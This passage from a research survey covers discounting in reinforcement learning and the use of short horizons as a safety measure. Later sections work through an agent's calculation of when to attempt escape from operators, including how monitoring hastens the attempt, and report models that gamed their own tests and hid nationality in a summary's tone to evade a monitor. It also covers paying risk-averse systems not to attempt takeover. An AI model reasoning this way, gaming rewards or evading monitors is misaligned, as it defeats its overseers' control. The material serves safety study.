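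The approximation is worst at long delays. Learning becomes unstable as γ approaches 1, so Fedus and colleagues cap γ. If k = 1 and the largest γ is 0.99, the weight at delay t becomes 0.99^(t+1)/(t+1). At 100 steps that is 36% of the intended weight, and at 1,000 steps it is 0.004%. A designer who chose a hyperbola to make the agent give weight to distant rewards gets that effect only up to roughly the effective horizon of the largest γ.

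### Pathworld and Atari

In Pathworld, a test environment from the same study, the agent's only decision is which path to take. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. Fedus and colleagues trained the agent with hyperbolic weights and no risk of death. They then tested it without discounting, but with a risk of death at each step that stayed constant within an episode. For each episode, they drew this risk from the distribution that makes hyperbolic weights with k = 0.05 correct.

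The hyperbolic agent estimated each path's value with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 to 2.809 for agents with a single discount factor.

Accurate values didn't necessarily lead to a better choice. By the hyperbolic formula, paths 4 and 5 tie for best, at 2.22 each. An agent with γ = 0.975 values path 4 too highly, at 2.67, but still picks it. Its errors would lead to a worse choice if the options were a 4-step path that pays 2 and an 81-step path that pays 9. The longer path is slightly better under this risk (1.78 against 1.67), but the agent values it at 1.16 and the shorter path at 1.81, so it takes the shorter one.

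The advantage also depends on knowing the risk. The error rose to 0.493 when the agent assumed a k twice the true value, and to 0.814 when it assumed half the true value, which is worse than the best single discount factor. When the risk came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic error was 0.235 and the error at γ = 0.975 was 0.266.

Fedus and colleagues next added their method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games. The hyperbolic version outperformed Rainbow in 14 of 19 games, with three runs per game. To find out why, they built another version that learned values for the same range of discount factors but chose actions using a single fixed γ. It did nearly as well, and the difference wasn't significant.

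The improvement therefore seems to come from learning about many horizons at once, which gives the network's shared layers more to learn from. Without this comparison, 14 wins out of 19 would have looked like evidence for hyperbolic preferences. A designer who changes an agent's discount function should likewise compare the new agent with one that has the same added components but keeps the old discount function.

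The shape of the discount function could still matter in other settings. Fedus and colleagues expect hyperbolic discounting to help when the agent faces an unknown level of risk and has to choose between small early rewards and large late ones. Atari games have little risk of that kind. Game scores also don't show whether the two versions differed in how long they would wait for a reward.

### Policies that change with time

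Schultheis and colleagues object that the policy in this method is static, meaning that it depends on the state alone. Moghimi and colleagues call the approach "theoretically incoherent", because the agent restarts its discount curve at every step and so isn't maximising any single objective. An agent that keeps to one hyperbolic curve, measured from the start of the episode, may need to act differently in the same state at step 5 and at step 500, which a static policy doesn't allow.

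Schultheis and colleagues make time part of the problem. In their continuous-time version, the value V(x, t) of being in state x at time t satisfies

α(t)V(x, t) = the maximum over actions of [reward rate + change in V as time passes + expected change in V as the state moves]

where α(t) is the hazard rate. With exponential discounting, α is constant and the middle term disappears. With hyperbolic discounting, α(t) falls over time. They train a network to output V by picking random states and times, measuring the gap between the two sides of the equation, and adjusting the network to reduce it. This requires a model of how the environment behaves.

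Moghimi and colleagues keep the set of exponential values but change their weights over time. At step t, the weight on each discount factor is proportional to its starting weight times γ^t, so weight gradually shifts to the larger discount factors. If an agent starts with equal weights on γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the second has 99% of the weight by step 50.

On 39 of 50 Atari games, this agent beat a version that restarts the discount curve. The mean improvement was 40% and the median was 18%. Each game had three runs of 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual length. The new agent kept a considerable advantage when the other agent also received the time as an input. Both agents used the same hyperbolic function, so these results aren't evidence that hyperbolic discounting beats exponential discounting. Moghimi and colleagues consider exponential discounting adequate for long tasks where learning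 is hard to keep stable.

Their simulated investor gives more direct evidence that a discount function can change what a trained agent does. The investor could pay for one goal halfway through the task and a more expensive one at the end. When the later goal was worth twice as much and the task lasted 30 periods, a risk-neutral hyperbolic agent achieved the early goal substantially more often than an exponential one. The effect was weaker in risk-averse agents, which tended to achieve a goal as soon as they could.

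In tasks that never end, the multiplier from one step to the next approaches 1 under hyperbolic discounting, and the value estimates may not converge. Moghimi and colleagues suggest capping the multiplier. With weights of 1/(1+t) and a cap of 0.99, the agent discounts hyperbolically for about 100 steps and exponentially after that, so it again gives very distant rewards less weight than hyperbolic discounting would.

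Ko and Huh avoid the recursion by using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition from control theory that the best action must meet at each moment. Their method first trains a rough policy by simulating whole runs and adjusting the policy to raise their discounted return. To choose an action, it then simulates many futures from the current state and calculates how much the return would change if that state were slightly different. It picks the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the state, with the effect weighted by that rate of change.

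They tested the method on control problems for which they could calculate the correct policy. The table gives the error in the learned policy, averaged over ten runs. The problems differ, so errors are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Weights tied to the date | Sliding hyperbolic weights | Hyperbolic weights with changing k |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard actor-critic method | 0.251 | 0.466 | 0.268 |
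| PINN, a network fitted to the value equation | 1.11 | 0.067 | 0.264 |
| Deep BSDE or BSVIE, networks fitted to a backward equation | 0.195 | 0.064 | 1.29 |
| Rough policy only | 0.038 | 0.232 | 0.115 |
| Full Pontryagin method | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The PINN is the closest of these to Schultheis and colleagues' approach. The comparison with PPO is uneven because PPO learns from experience alone, while the new method needs a differentiable simulator. But the rough policy used the same simulator, and the second stage reduced that policy's error by a factor of 2.6 to 67.

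These methods also produce different agents from the same hyperbolic discount function, so specifying only "hyperbolic, k = 1" does not determine which agent a designer gets. In the earlier choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, Fedus and colleagues' agent would take the 16, like a naive agent. An agent trained by Moghimi and colleagues' method would wait for the 30, like a precommitted one. For sliding weights, Ko and Huh aim for the equilibrium of a sophisticated agent.

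### When an exponential stand-in works better

Following the correct discount function can be worse than following a simple substitute. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin et al., 2025) studied an AI system that helps a person reach a distant goal, such as keeping up physical therapy instead of watching television. At each step, the system can either nudge the person to be more patient or do nothing. It needs a model of how the person discounts to tell when a nudge is necessary. The people were simulated agents that discounted hyperbolically, in small worlds of 8 to 20 states.

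The substitute is an exponential model with γ = 1/(1+k). It matches the hyperbola after one step and falls faster after that. At k = 1, its weight after three steps is 0.125, compared with 0.25 for the hyperbola. The model therefore never overestimates the person's patience. For a simplified version of the task, Moore and colleagues prove that a system with this model never misses a necessary nudge if it also assumes that nudges are as effective as possible.

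Moore and colleagues compared hyperbolic and exponential models in 1,000 random worlds. The hyperbolic model did as well as the ideal system when the system knew how actions led from state to state, but it earned less reward than the exponential model when the system had to learn those transitions from experience. The hyperbolic model predicted the simulated people's values more accurately, but its mistakes led to more missed nudges. They tried five ways of averaging over discount factors and up to 2,000 samples, but none closed the gap, even though the hyperbolic model took orders of magnitude more computation. This is likely because the average includes discount factors near 1, and values over long horizons magnify errors in the learned transitions.

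Several features of the test favoured the exponential model. The system lost 0.1 for each nudge but lost 1, instead of gaining 1, if the person ended up at the distraction. Underestimating the person's patience therefore led to smaller losses than overestimating it. Every episode also began in a state where a nudge was necessary. And the exponential model assumed that nudges had the largest possible effect, while the hyperbolic model used their true effect, so the two differed in more than their discounting. The experiment concerns modelling someone else's time preference, but a designer who trains an agent on hyperbolic values computed from learned transitions could have the same problem with noise.

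### Training with a lower γ than intended

Designers who want exponential discounting often train with a lower γ than the one they want the agent to follow, to make learning more reliable. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) studies this practice as a form of regularisation, a technique that stops a learner from fitting the quirks of limited data.

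Let γₑ be the discount factor the designer cares about and γ the lower one used in training. For basic TD learning, Amit and colleagues prove that training with γ gives exactly the same estimates as training with γₑ plus a penalty of

λV(s)², with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)

if the designer also multiplies the rewards by γₑ/γ and divides the learning rate by the same number. With γₑ = 0.99, λ is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.12 at γ = 0.8. The penalty pulls large estimates towards zero, so a few lucky rewards have less influence on the policy.

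In tests on 1,000 random grids, lowering γ helped most when data were scarce and spread evenly over the states. It also helped more when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment, because a short run was then less representative. Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them all without discounting. The best γ for training was around 0.99 with 200,000 steps, and lower values were generally better with less data.

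Lowering γ for this reason can still make the agent impatient. As data accumulate, the estimates approach the true values for the lower γ, so if a switching point lies between γ and γₑ, the agent will settle on a policy the designer didn't want.

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, found further unintended consequences. They note that designers of systems for medicine, mobile health and education often plan with a low γ, or even with γ = 0. They prove that an agent planning with (1−ε)γ has the same optimal policy as one that plans with γ but believes that, with probability ε, its next state will come from one fixed distribution, whatever its current state and action. This random jump adds the same constant to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Without that constant, the recursion is the ordinary one with the lower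 discount factor.

With a true γ of 0.99 and a planning γ of 0.9, ε is 1/11. The agent plans as if one action in eleven had no influence on what happened next. This assumption is dangerous in an environment with traps, because the agent makes the same plan as a patient agent that expects chance to move it out of any trap within about eleven steps.

The implied belief is also strongest for the actions with the most data, where it is least needed. A statistician could express its strength as a number of imaginary observations added to the real ones. For ε to be 1/11 everywhere, an action with 1,000 real observations needs 100 imaginary ones, while an action with 10 needs only one. A sensible learner would rely on prior beliefs most where it had seen least. Amit and colleagues' penalty has the same flaw, because it applies less to rarely visited states.

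Rathnam and colleagues recommend setting the amount of regularisation separately for each state and action. Even a simpler method, which adds the same number of imaginary observations for every state and action, outperformed a lower γ across their test environments. Both methods also let the designer keep γ at the value that matches the intended patience.

### Discounts that training sets

*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to set γ for each state. It limits γ to between 0.9 and 0.999, which corresponds to effective horizons of 10 to 1,000 steps.

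If this network is trained in the obvious way, to reduce the gap between the agent's estimate V(s) and the TD target, r + γ(s)V(s′), it can do so just by lowering γ(s). A lower γ(s) makes the target depend less on uncertain later values, so the gap shrinks without the network learning anything about the task. In a simulated navigation task, γ collapsed to about 0.911 in nearly every state, with a standard deviation of 0.0014.

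To prevent this collapse, Wang and colleagues train γ(s) so that r + γ(s)V(s′) matches a return measured over several steps with a separate reference discount. In the same task, γ then averaged 0.971, with a standard deviation of 0.022, and the agent scored about 27.2, against 26.4 for the collapsed version. Because the scores are so close, a designer who looked only at them could easily miss that the collapse had cut the typical effective horizon from about 34 steps to 11.

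SAC, a common algorithm, scored higher with the learned discount than with a fixed γ of 0.99 on a simulated humanoid (6,908 against 5,371) and a four-legged robot (4,129 against 3,101, with wide variation between runs). Fixing γ at the learned average did worse than letting it vary. Wang and colleagues also used the system to recommend coupons to about a million users of JD Logistics, a delivery company, in a four-week trial. Learned discounts produced more orders per user than standard SAC, with almost the same spending on coupons relative to sales.

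The agent performs better but is harder to predict. The designer sets a range for γ and a training target, and the network learns the values of γ that make short and longer estimates agree. Those values may not match how patient the designer wants the agent to be. A future reward is weighted by the product of the discount factors on the way to it, so its weight depends on the route. A reward of 100 that is 50 steps away is worth 7.7 if γ is 0.95 in every state along the way, and 60.5 if γ is 0.99. The agent may therefore prefer one of two equally long routes to the same reward for a reason the designer didn't intend.

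The designer also cannot calculate switching points in advance, because the discount function keeps changing during training. Wang and colleagues prove that learning converges in small problems with a frozen discount function, but not when the discount, the values and the policy all change together.

After training, the designer can feed any state into the discount network and read off its γ. On the four-legged robot, for instance, γ varied with the height and speed of the body. But this γ is the discount used in training, and the policy doesn't use the discount network when it picks an action. If γ changed late in training, the policy may still reflect earlier values. The designer could reduce this mismatch by freezing the discount network and training the policy for longer before testing how patient the agent is.

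## Shortening the horizon to limit power-seeking and reward hacking

Designers may also want a short horizon as a safety measure. Deceiving overseers, or quietly gathering resources until nobody can switch the system off, usually means giving something up now for a larger gain later, so an agent that gives no weight to the later gain has no reason to do either.

### The case for a short horizon

Suppose a scheme requires an agent to give up 1 unit of reward now to receive 1 million units after 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 43 at the start, so the scheme is worthwhile. At γ = 0.98, it is worth only 0.002, so the agent does better by behaving well. The switching point is about 0.986, and it would drop to 0.973 if the later reward were 1 trillion. Exponential discounting therefore never rules out a scheme entirely, because a large enough reward can make up for any delay.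 A hard cut-off does rule out schemes whose reward arrives after it, because those rewards have zero weight.

*Can time preferences make AI safe?* applies a cut-off to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. The oracle's utility drops to zero at a set date and stays there. If a deception would take ten years to pay off and the date is one year away, the oracle gains nothing by starting it. It might even describe the scheme to its operators if a truthful answer earned utility now. The oracle would need a reliable clock that it can't alter, perhaps one based on radioactive decay.

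Under fixed-lifetime discounting, an oracle values reward only up to a fixed date, so its plans would be time consistent. But after that date it would have no reason to answer truthfully, or at all, so the operators would have to keep replacing it.

A more general version of the argument concerns scheming, in which an AI system fakes good behaviour during training so that it can pursue other goals later. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper on a different safety measure by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a system can scheme only if it understands its situation and cares about more than the immediate future. A system with only short-term goals therefore lacks the motive. But developers want AI systems to make scientific discoveries and run businesses, and Forethought thinks such work probably requires long-term goals too.

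### How a myopic agent could still look ahead

*Open Problems with Myopia* examines agents with γ = 0. One attractive design is a myopic imitator, which does whatever it predicts a human would do now. It would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier.

The essay tests such designs with a thought experiment. An agent can press a button to gain 1 point in the current episode, but it then loses 10 points in the next one. Not pressing the button means giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive agent would, so the designer wants the agent to press it. An agent that cares only about the current episode seems certain to press it.

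The agent may not press if it reasons about other copies of itself. If the agent in every episode presses, each one after the first gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9, whereas each gets 0 if none presses. An agent that expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does may therefore conclude that not pressing is associated with the better outcome, even though it cares only about its own episode.

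Uncertainty about the current step can have the same effect. Suppose that pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past step 1,000 expects to lose more than the 1 point it would gain, so it refrains. A system that can't tell whether it is in training or in use could reason similarly.

The agent's goal also matters, because an agent could care only about the present and want, at every moment, not to press the button. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't determine what an agent does without further assumptions about its beliefs, its goal and how it makes decisions. The essay suggests building agents that ignore arguments about copies and uncertain dates, but concedes that the obvious candidate would have a reason to modify itself. It also warns that short-horizon training may not produce short-sighted reasoning.

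### Power as a function of γ

The worry about long horizons has a mathematical basis in the work of Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V*(s, γ) is the highest return available from s under a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s already, which the agent can't affect. The average runs over a range of possible reward functions. Since the weights of all later steps add up to γ/(1−γ), the factor in front converts the result into a reward per step.

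Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2 at any γ. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. Turner and colleagues also describe a state whose power varies with γ, where the agent can stay or visit a neighbour but must return immediately after a visit. Its power is 2/3 for γ near 0, because only the next step counts, and 0.58 for γ near 1, because the agent can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step.

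A small example shows how patience affects the choice itself. An agent can let people switch it off, which leaves it in one state forever, or it can enter a hall with three rooms, pick one and stay there. Again, each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. If c is the reward per step for being off, h the reward for the hall and M the best of the three rooms, entering the hall is optimal when

(1−γ)h + γM > c

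Since c is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chance that it is below the left-hand side equals the left-hand side's average. The average of h is 1/2 and the average of M is 3/4, so the chance is 1/2 + γ/4. A fully myopic agent avoids being switched off under half of the reward functions, an agent with γ = 0.9 under 72.5% of them, and a very patient one under almost 75%. With 99 rooms, the figure for a very patient agent rises to 99%.

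Turner and colleagues generalise this pattern by proving that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open. An example is a choice where one option leads to a copy of everything the other offers, and more. Many environments in which people can shut the agent down have this structure.

Impatience can change which options give an agent the most power. Suppose the agent chooses between a small hall with two rooms and a corridor that leads, one step later, to a hall with nine. The small hall has a power of 2/3 at any γ, while the corridor has a power of 0.5 + 0.4γ, so the corridor is more powerful only when γ is above about 0.42. An impatient agent may therefore still seek power, but favour options it can use sooner.

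These results are weaker evidence about real systems than the word "power" suggests. They are based on counting reward functions, but designers don't pick reward functions at random, and the measure of power depends on the range of reward functions chosen. For example, if that range only rewards being switched off, the off state has the most power. An agent can also keep its options open without controlling people, as a robot does by staying in the middle of a warehouse. The main theorems concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave extending them to learned policies for later work. A trained agent may be far from optimal, or may not have learned to discount with the γ its designers used.

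### When impatience brings a harmful act forward

A short horizon can make an agent act sooner. Suppose an agent wants to escape its operators' control and can try only once. It has a 5% chance of succeeding now and a 60% chance if it waits 100 steps. It waits if 0.6 × γ^100 is more than 0.05, which requires γ to exceed about 0.975, an effective horizon of about 41 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore waits, while one with γ = 0.95 tries immediately.

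With a single agent, the early attempt may well be better for the operators, because it fails 95% of the time and a failure warns them while the system is still weak. But if operators run many copies and ignore or miss the failures, 18 independent attempts with a 5% chance of success each give about a 60% chance that at least one succeeds. Early attempts also leave operators less time to discover the agent's aim before it acts.

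Monitoring can also make a patient agent try sooner, because the risk of detection works like a hazard rate. If operators have a 2% chance per step of catching an agent with γ = 0.99 while it waits, the agent behaves as if its discount factor were 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.970. That is below the switching point, so it tries at once. A cut-off date has a similar effect. With 150 steps left, the question-answering oracle would wait for the better chance, but with 80 left it would have to try at once or not at all.

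All these agents choose between attempts, but the designer would prefer the agent to make none. Whether a lower γ achieves that depends on how long a successful attempt takes to pay off. Suppose ordinary work pays 1 per step forever, and an attempt ends that income but has a 5% chance of bringing in 100 per step instead. If the 100 starts immediately, the attempt is worth five times as much as the work at every γ. If it starts after 50 steps, the attempt is worthwhile only when γ is above 0.968. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 would therefore prevent the delayed attempt but not the immediate one.

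### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A fully myopic agent is also of limited use, because many good actions pay off late. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by getting the foresight from somewhere else. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, training makes the agent favour the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval

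Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens next. Training does not credit the action with rewards from later steps, so the training discount is γ = 0 and the agent takes the future into account only through the approval.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward in an unwanted way by combining two or more steps that work only together. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and then pass it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforces the weakening. Under MONA, the reward for weakening the test depends only on how good an idea the overseer thinks it is at the time. The overseer can therefore avoid reinforcing this step without recognising it as a trick, as long as it doesn't look like a good idea.

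Farquhar and colleagues support this with a theorem about incentives. An ordinary agent can raise its return by influencing any later state or reward, while a MONA agent can do so only by influencing its current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action, and MONA does nothing to prevent single-step hacks.

### Results in three test environments

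In the first environment, a programming task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten test cases for a problem and then writes code to solve it. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not for how well they cover the problem. The reward for the code depends on the share of the model's own tests that the code passes, with a small penalty for length.

After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, models under ordinary training got higher measured reward than those trained with MONA but did much worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether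 the reward for the code was also used to train the model's test writing. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to improve, and they think this affected how it explored and learned.

In the second environment, the same model reviews invented loan applications. It first summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. Correct decisions earn 1 and wrong ones lose 1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

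Ordinary training exceeded that limit while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's tiny surplus of income over expenses as a very low debt-to-income ratio, but wrote that the same margin needed careful consideration for an otherwise identical English teacher. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored roughly 0.4 with or without the swap. The researchers ran each method five times.

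The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. In one experiment, they accidentally reversed the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead.

Both language-model environments have only two steps, so MONA shortened the horizon from two to one. The evidence on longer horizons comes from Camera Dropbox, a simple simulated world. An agent on a four-by-four grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, and the designer wants only one box in the hole. The agent can get more reward by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Since episodes last at most 50 steps, the penalty for the extra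 steps is always smaller than the reward for the second box.

Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often, although the approval was the same. When they made the approval noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but at some horizons it still performed well without hacking. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe.

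MONA training also removed the behaviour from an agent that started with a policy of always blocking the camera. This is useful evidence because a myopic agent might avoid the hack only because it never comes across it. However, the approval in this environment came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which designers of real systems won't have.

### What the overseer can't judge

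MONA's safety depends on keeping approval separate from outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval of a loan summary on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to influence the fixed copy through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

They rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest and most restrictive, the overseer approves only steps that would help it finish the task itself. In the main language-model experiments, the overseer instead predicts how useful each step will be. Handing the prediction to a market or a research team would allow cleverer plans, but traders who spotted the hidden nationality might bid up the summary because it would earn a high reward. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish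 the task in the real environment and approves whatever earned the most reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The drawback of MONA is that an agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see its merit. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

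This doesn't limit a MONA agent to human performance. If approval equals the return an expert would get from the next state onwards, the agent picks the step that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert's. They also prove that if approval equals the best possible return from the next state, the myopic agent finds the optimal policy for the whole task. An agent trained with γ = 0 can therefore behave exactly like a far-sighted one, and if the underlying reward is flawed, it will use the same hacks.

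Designers can choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode, but safety and performance don't consistently rise or fall as it grows. In one example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91. A short-sighted agent can also stumble on the first half of a hack because that half is rewarded immediately, then complete it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but because of it they can't prove that MONA excludes any particular class of hacks. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

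*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that ordinary training in Camera Dropbox ended with the agent hacking in 91.5% of cases and behaving as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath took these figures from the original team's released data, so they confirm the published result but are not from an independent repetition of the training.

Heath's new experiments replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers predicted how likely each action was to lead to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the difference between the predictions served as approval. The best run had no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Most settings also had only one run. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity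 to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The classifiers also had to learn what hacking looks like, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise it.

### Risk aversion as an alternative

Forethought proposes a way to get a similar result without shortening the horizon. Developers would train AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, so that each extra unit is worth less to the system than the one before. Such a system would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have goals that its developers didn't intend, they could pay it a small wage to spend on those goals, and it would prefer the wage to a gamble on taking over.

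Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion, under which the utility of wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

A higher α means more risk aversion, and utility never exceeds 1 however large w becomes. Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar, a takeover attempt has a 50% chance of success, and the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Success brings almost unlimited wealth, with a utility of about 1, so the system cooperates if

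0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds when x is at least $394. A risk-neutral system in the same position would want nearly all the wealth in the universe. The general condition is that payment must seem likelier than a successful takeover. The agent with a 60% chance of escaping after 100 steps would stay for about $139 if it were 80% sure of being paid. A system that is nearly certain of success can't be bought this way, and Forethought offers the proposal for the less powerful systems that are likely to come first.

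A system with a shorter horizon has to be paid more, especially if the payment is delayed. If the system discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has a present value of $394. At 50% a year, the wage would have to be about 54 cents a day to be worth the same. For work that people can judge only after five years, such as research on AI safety, Forethought calculates a payment of $633 at a 10% discount rate. The payment would be nearly $3,000 at 50%, and about $39 million for a system that gives each year a tenth of the weight of the year before.

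A short horizon does little to make takeover less attractive to the same risk-averse system. A trillion dollars in ten years, discounted at 50% a year, is worth $17 billion now, which still has a utility of about 1. Risk aversion limits how much a vast prize is worth, while a short horizon reduces the weight of a late one.

Too much risk aversion, like impatience, causes its own kind of misbehaviour. For example, a system might choose between stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success and cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. With a risk aversion of α = 0.01 it cooperates, but above about α = 0.07 it steals. Forethought also warns that a risk-averse system might refuse instructions that slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. The largest uncertainty is whether risk aversion trained on small gambles would hold when the system had a real chance of taking over, which nobody can safely test.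 Forethought reports that in early experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with enormous stakes.

Current models are less risk-averse than the target. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures how much expected value a model will give up to avoid risk. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the figure rises from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it rises from 10% to 24%. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stay close to risk-neutral at all stakes. By comparison, an agent with α = 0.01 would value a 50% chance of $10 million at $69, giving up more than 99.99% of the expected value.

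In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, with α = 0.01, and trained four language models to respond as if the description were always in front of them. The models became substantially more risk-averse. On two Qwen models, the best versions chose the right option 90% and 95% of the time in tests with an unfamiliar format, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the standard format. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became so cautious that it turned down favourable gambles in every item of one test.

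The training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate reward on a standard set of questions, which was the largest consistent side effect. Their power-seeking answers changed only modestly. These questionnaire answers may not predict how the models would act over a long task. If they do, training a system for risk aversion will also shorten its horizon, and the developer will have to offer it more when payment is delayed.

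## Testing whether long-range behaviour appears anyway

Training an agent with a short horizon doesn't guarantee short-horizon behaviour. Even if the learning algorithm gives later rewards no weight, another part of the training process may favour agents whose earlier actions have paid off. An agent can also acquire a goal with no time limit because pursuing that goal earned enough reward within the training horizon. Researchers can test for the first problem with very simple agents.

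### A game against one's past self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable, but its designer wants only the first. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it however long it trained, and revealed if it would.

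Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is the better choice for any γ above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects, even though constant cooperation gives more reward per step (0) than constant defection (−0.5). Cooperation here represents any sacrifice of present reward to improve later inputs, which a myopic agent should never make.

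The agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, and set γ to 0. On its own, this learner almost always passed the test.

### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

Krueger and colleagues then added meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusts the learners according to their results. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then slightly changes settings such as the learning rate.

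Agents in large populations now often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards and γ were the same as before. The outer loop ranked learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. A steady cooperator earned 0 on that step and a steady defector earned −0.5, so the loop copied the cooperator. Shorter intervals let the loop do this more often, and larger populations made it more likely that some learner would cooperate enough to rank highly.

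A supervised learning test gave the same result. A predictor had to guess two random quantities, both with a mean of zero, so the best immediate guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other on the next step. This raised the current squared error by about 0.25 and reduced the next step's error by the other quantity's variance. Ordinary training did not produce this strategy, but population-based training often did.

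The outer loop's longer time-scale only partly explains these failures, because agents also cooperated when T was 1 and the loop used a single step's reward. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five cooperators, each earning 0. If one starts to defect, it earns 0.5, and the loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. On the next step, the original defector earns −0.5. According to the reward table, the copy also drops to −0.5 one step later, and the loop then begins to replace both with cooperators. Even one step's reward partly reflects a policy's delayed effects, because a learner's current policy usually matches its last action.

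To separate the two mechanisms, Krueger and colleagues tested algorithms that each had only one of them. When REINFORCE served as the outer loop and maximised the total reward over T steps, agents cooperated only if T was above 1. The other algorithm, Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop, chose the action with the higher average reward so far, but had a 10% chance of acting at random. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled on cooperating most of the time.

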